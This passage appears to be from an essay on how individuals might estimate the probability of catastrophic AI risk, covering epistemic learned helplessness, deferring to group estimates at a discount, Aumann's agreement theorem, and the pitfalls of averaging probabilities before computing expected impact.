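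A person could also stop updating on arguments altogether. Scott Alexander called this "epistemic learned helplessness" in a blog post. He had read unorthodox books about ancient history and found them convincing, then read the rebuttals and found those just as convincing. He concluded that on subjects he knew little about, his being convinced was no evidence that an argument was right, so he would do better to go with the experts. In the calculation above, this means setting the 60% and 40% both to 50%. Every argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither Ruth nor Owen should move from 10%, however much they read.

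That advice is sensible for ancient history, where there are established experts to follow. On AI risk the experts disagree, so Ruth would have to decide which ones to trust. The advice would also keep her from ever revising her prior, wherever it came from. She has some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, and she could test it on questions that have since been settled, such as older forecasts about what AI would be able to do by 2026.

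### Deferring to a group at a discount

Someone with no time to weigh the arguments could start from other people's estimates and adjust them. One of Sempere's readers, who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called this deferring "at a discount". This reader found the arguments of people who knew a great deal about AI and gave high estimates fairly persuasive. They chose a somewhat lower figure, then reduced it again because of worries like Sempere's, ending up near 5%. Another reader asked why so many people stop at 5% when 0.1% would be no less reasonable, and suspected that 5% just meant "can't rule it out".

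Stating how much weight a group's estimate gets would help, because somebody who disagrees can then ask why the group deserves that weight. Suppose Owen would put the risk at 1% by himself and the group he is considering puts it at 25%, which are odds of 0.0101 and 0.333. If he weights them equally, he can multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives odds of 0.058, or a probability of 5.5%. If he gives the group a quarter of the weight, he gets 2.4%, and if he gives it three quarters, he gets 12%.

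Another problem with a fixed discount is that members of the group have an incentive to double their estimates if they know that outsiders halve them. The 80,000 Hours employee raised this possibility, though another reader saw no sign of it happening.

Deferring to one's own group is riskier, because its members may be deferring to one another. If Ruth adopts the average view on her forum, and the forum's members got theirs from the same course leaders who taught her, she counts the course leaders' opinion twice. The group's estimate can also look firmer as more people adopt it, even if nobody has learned anything new.

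Many outsiders know that the group has studied the arguments for years and still don't adopt its view. That is evidence against the view, though members often trust their group because outsiders haven't studied the arguments. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who have the same prior, reason correctly and know each other's estimates can't disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. These conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows they hold, knows that the other knows, and so on. If Ruth and Owen know each other's estimates and still disagree, a difference in what they have read can't be the whole explanation. They must also have different priors, or at least one of them must doubt that the other is reasoning well.

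One proposal from within effective altruism is to ask how a group came to hold its unusual view. Suppose the members of one group put the risk at 3% when they joined and 25% after years of research, while the members of another already put it at 25% when they joined. The first group's estimate is better evidence because something its members learned seems to have changed their minds, whereas the second group's may reflect only who was attracted to it. Often only insiders know this history, so Ruth may be better placed than Owen to judge how much her forum's estimate is worth. She would still have to check whether the research that changed people's minds included any sceptical work, since a one-sided diet could produce the same rise.

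An averaged probability can also mislead someone who has to act on it. Suppose Ruth is considering a job testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Her group thinks the risk is 20% and that such work could halve it, a reduction of 10 percentage points. Sceptics think the risk is 1% and that the work could cut it by a tenth, a reduction of 0.1 points. If she gives both views equal weight, the expected reduction is about 5 points. But if she averages the two risk estimates (10.5%) and the two estimates of how much the work would cut the risk (30%) separately, then multiplies them, she gets about 3 points. The second method undervalues the job because the people who think the risk is large also think the work would reduce it most.
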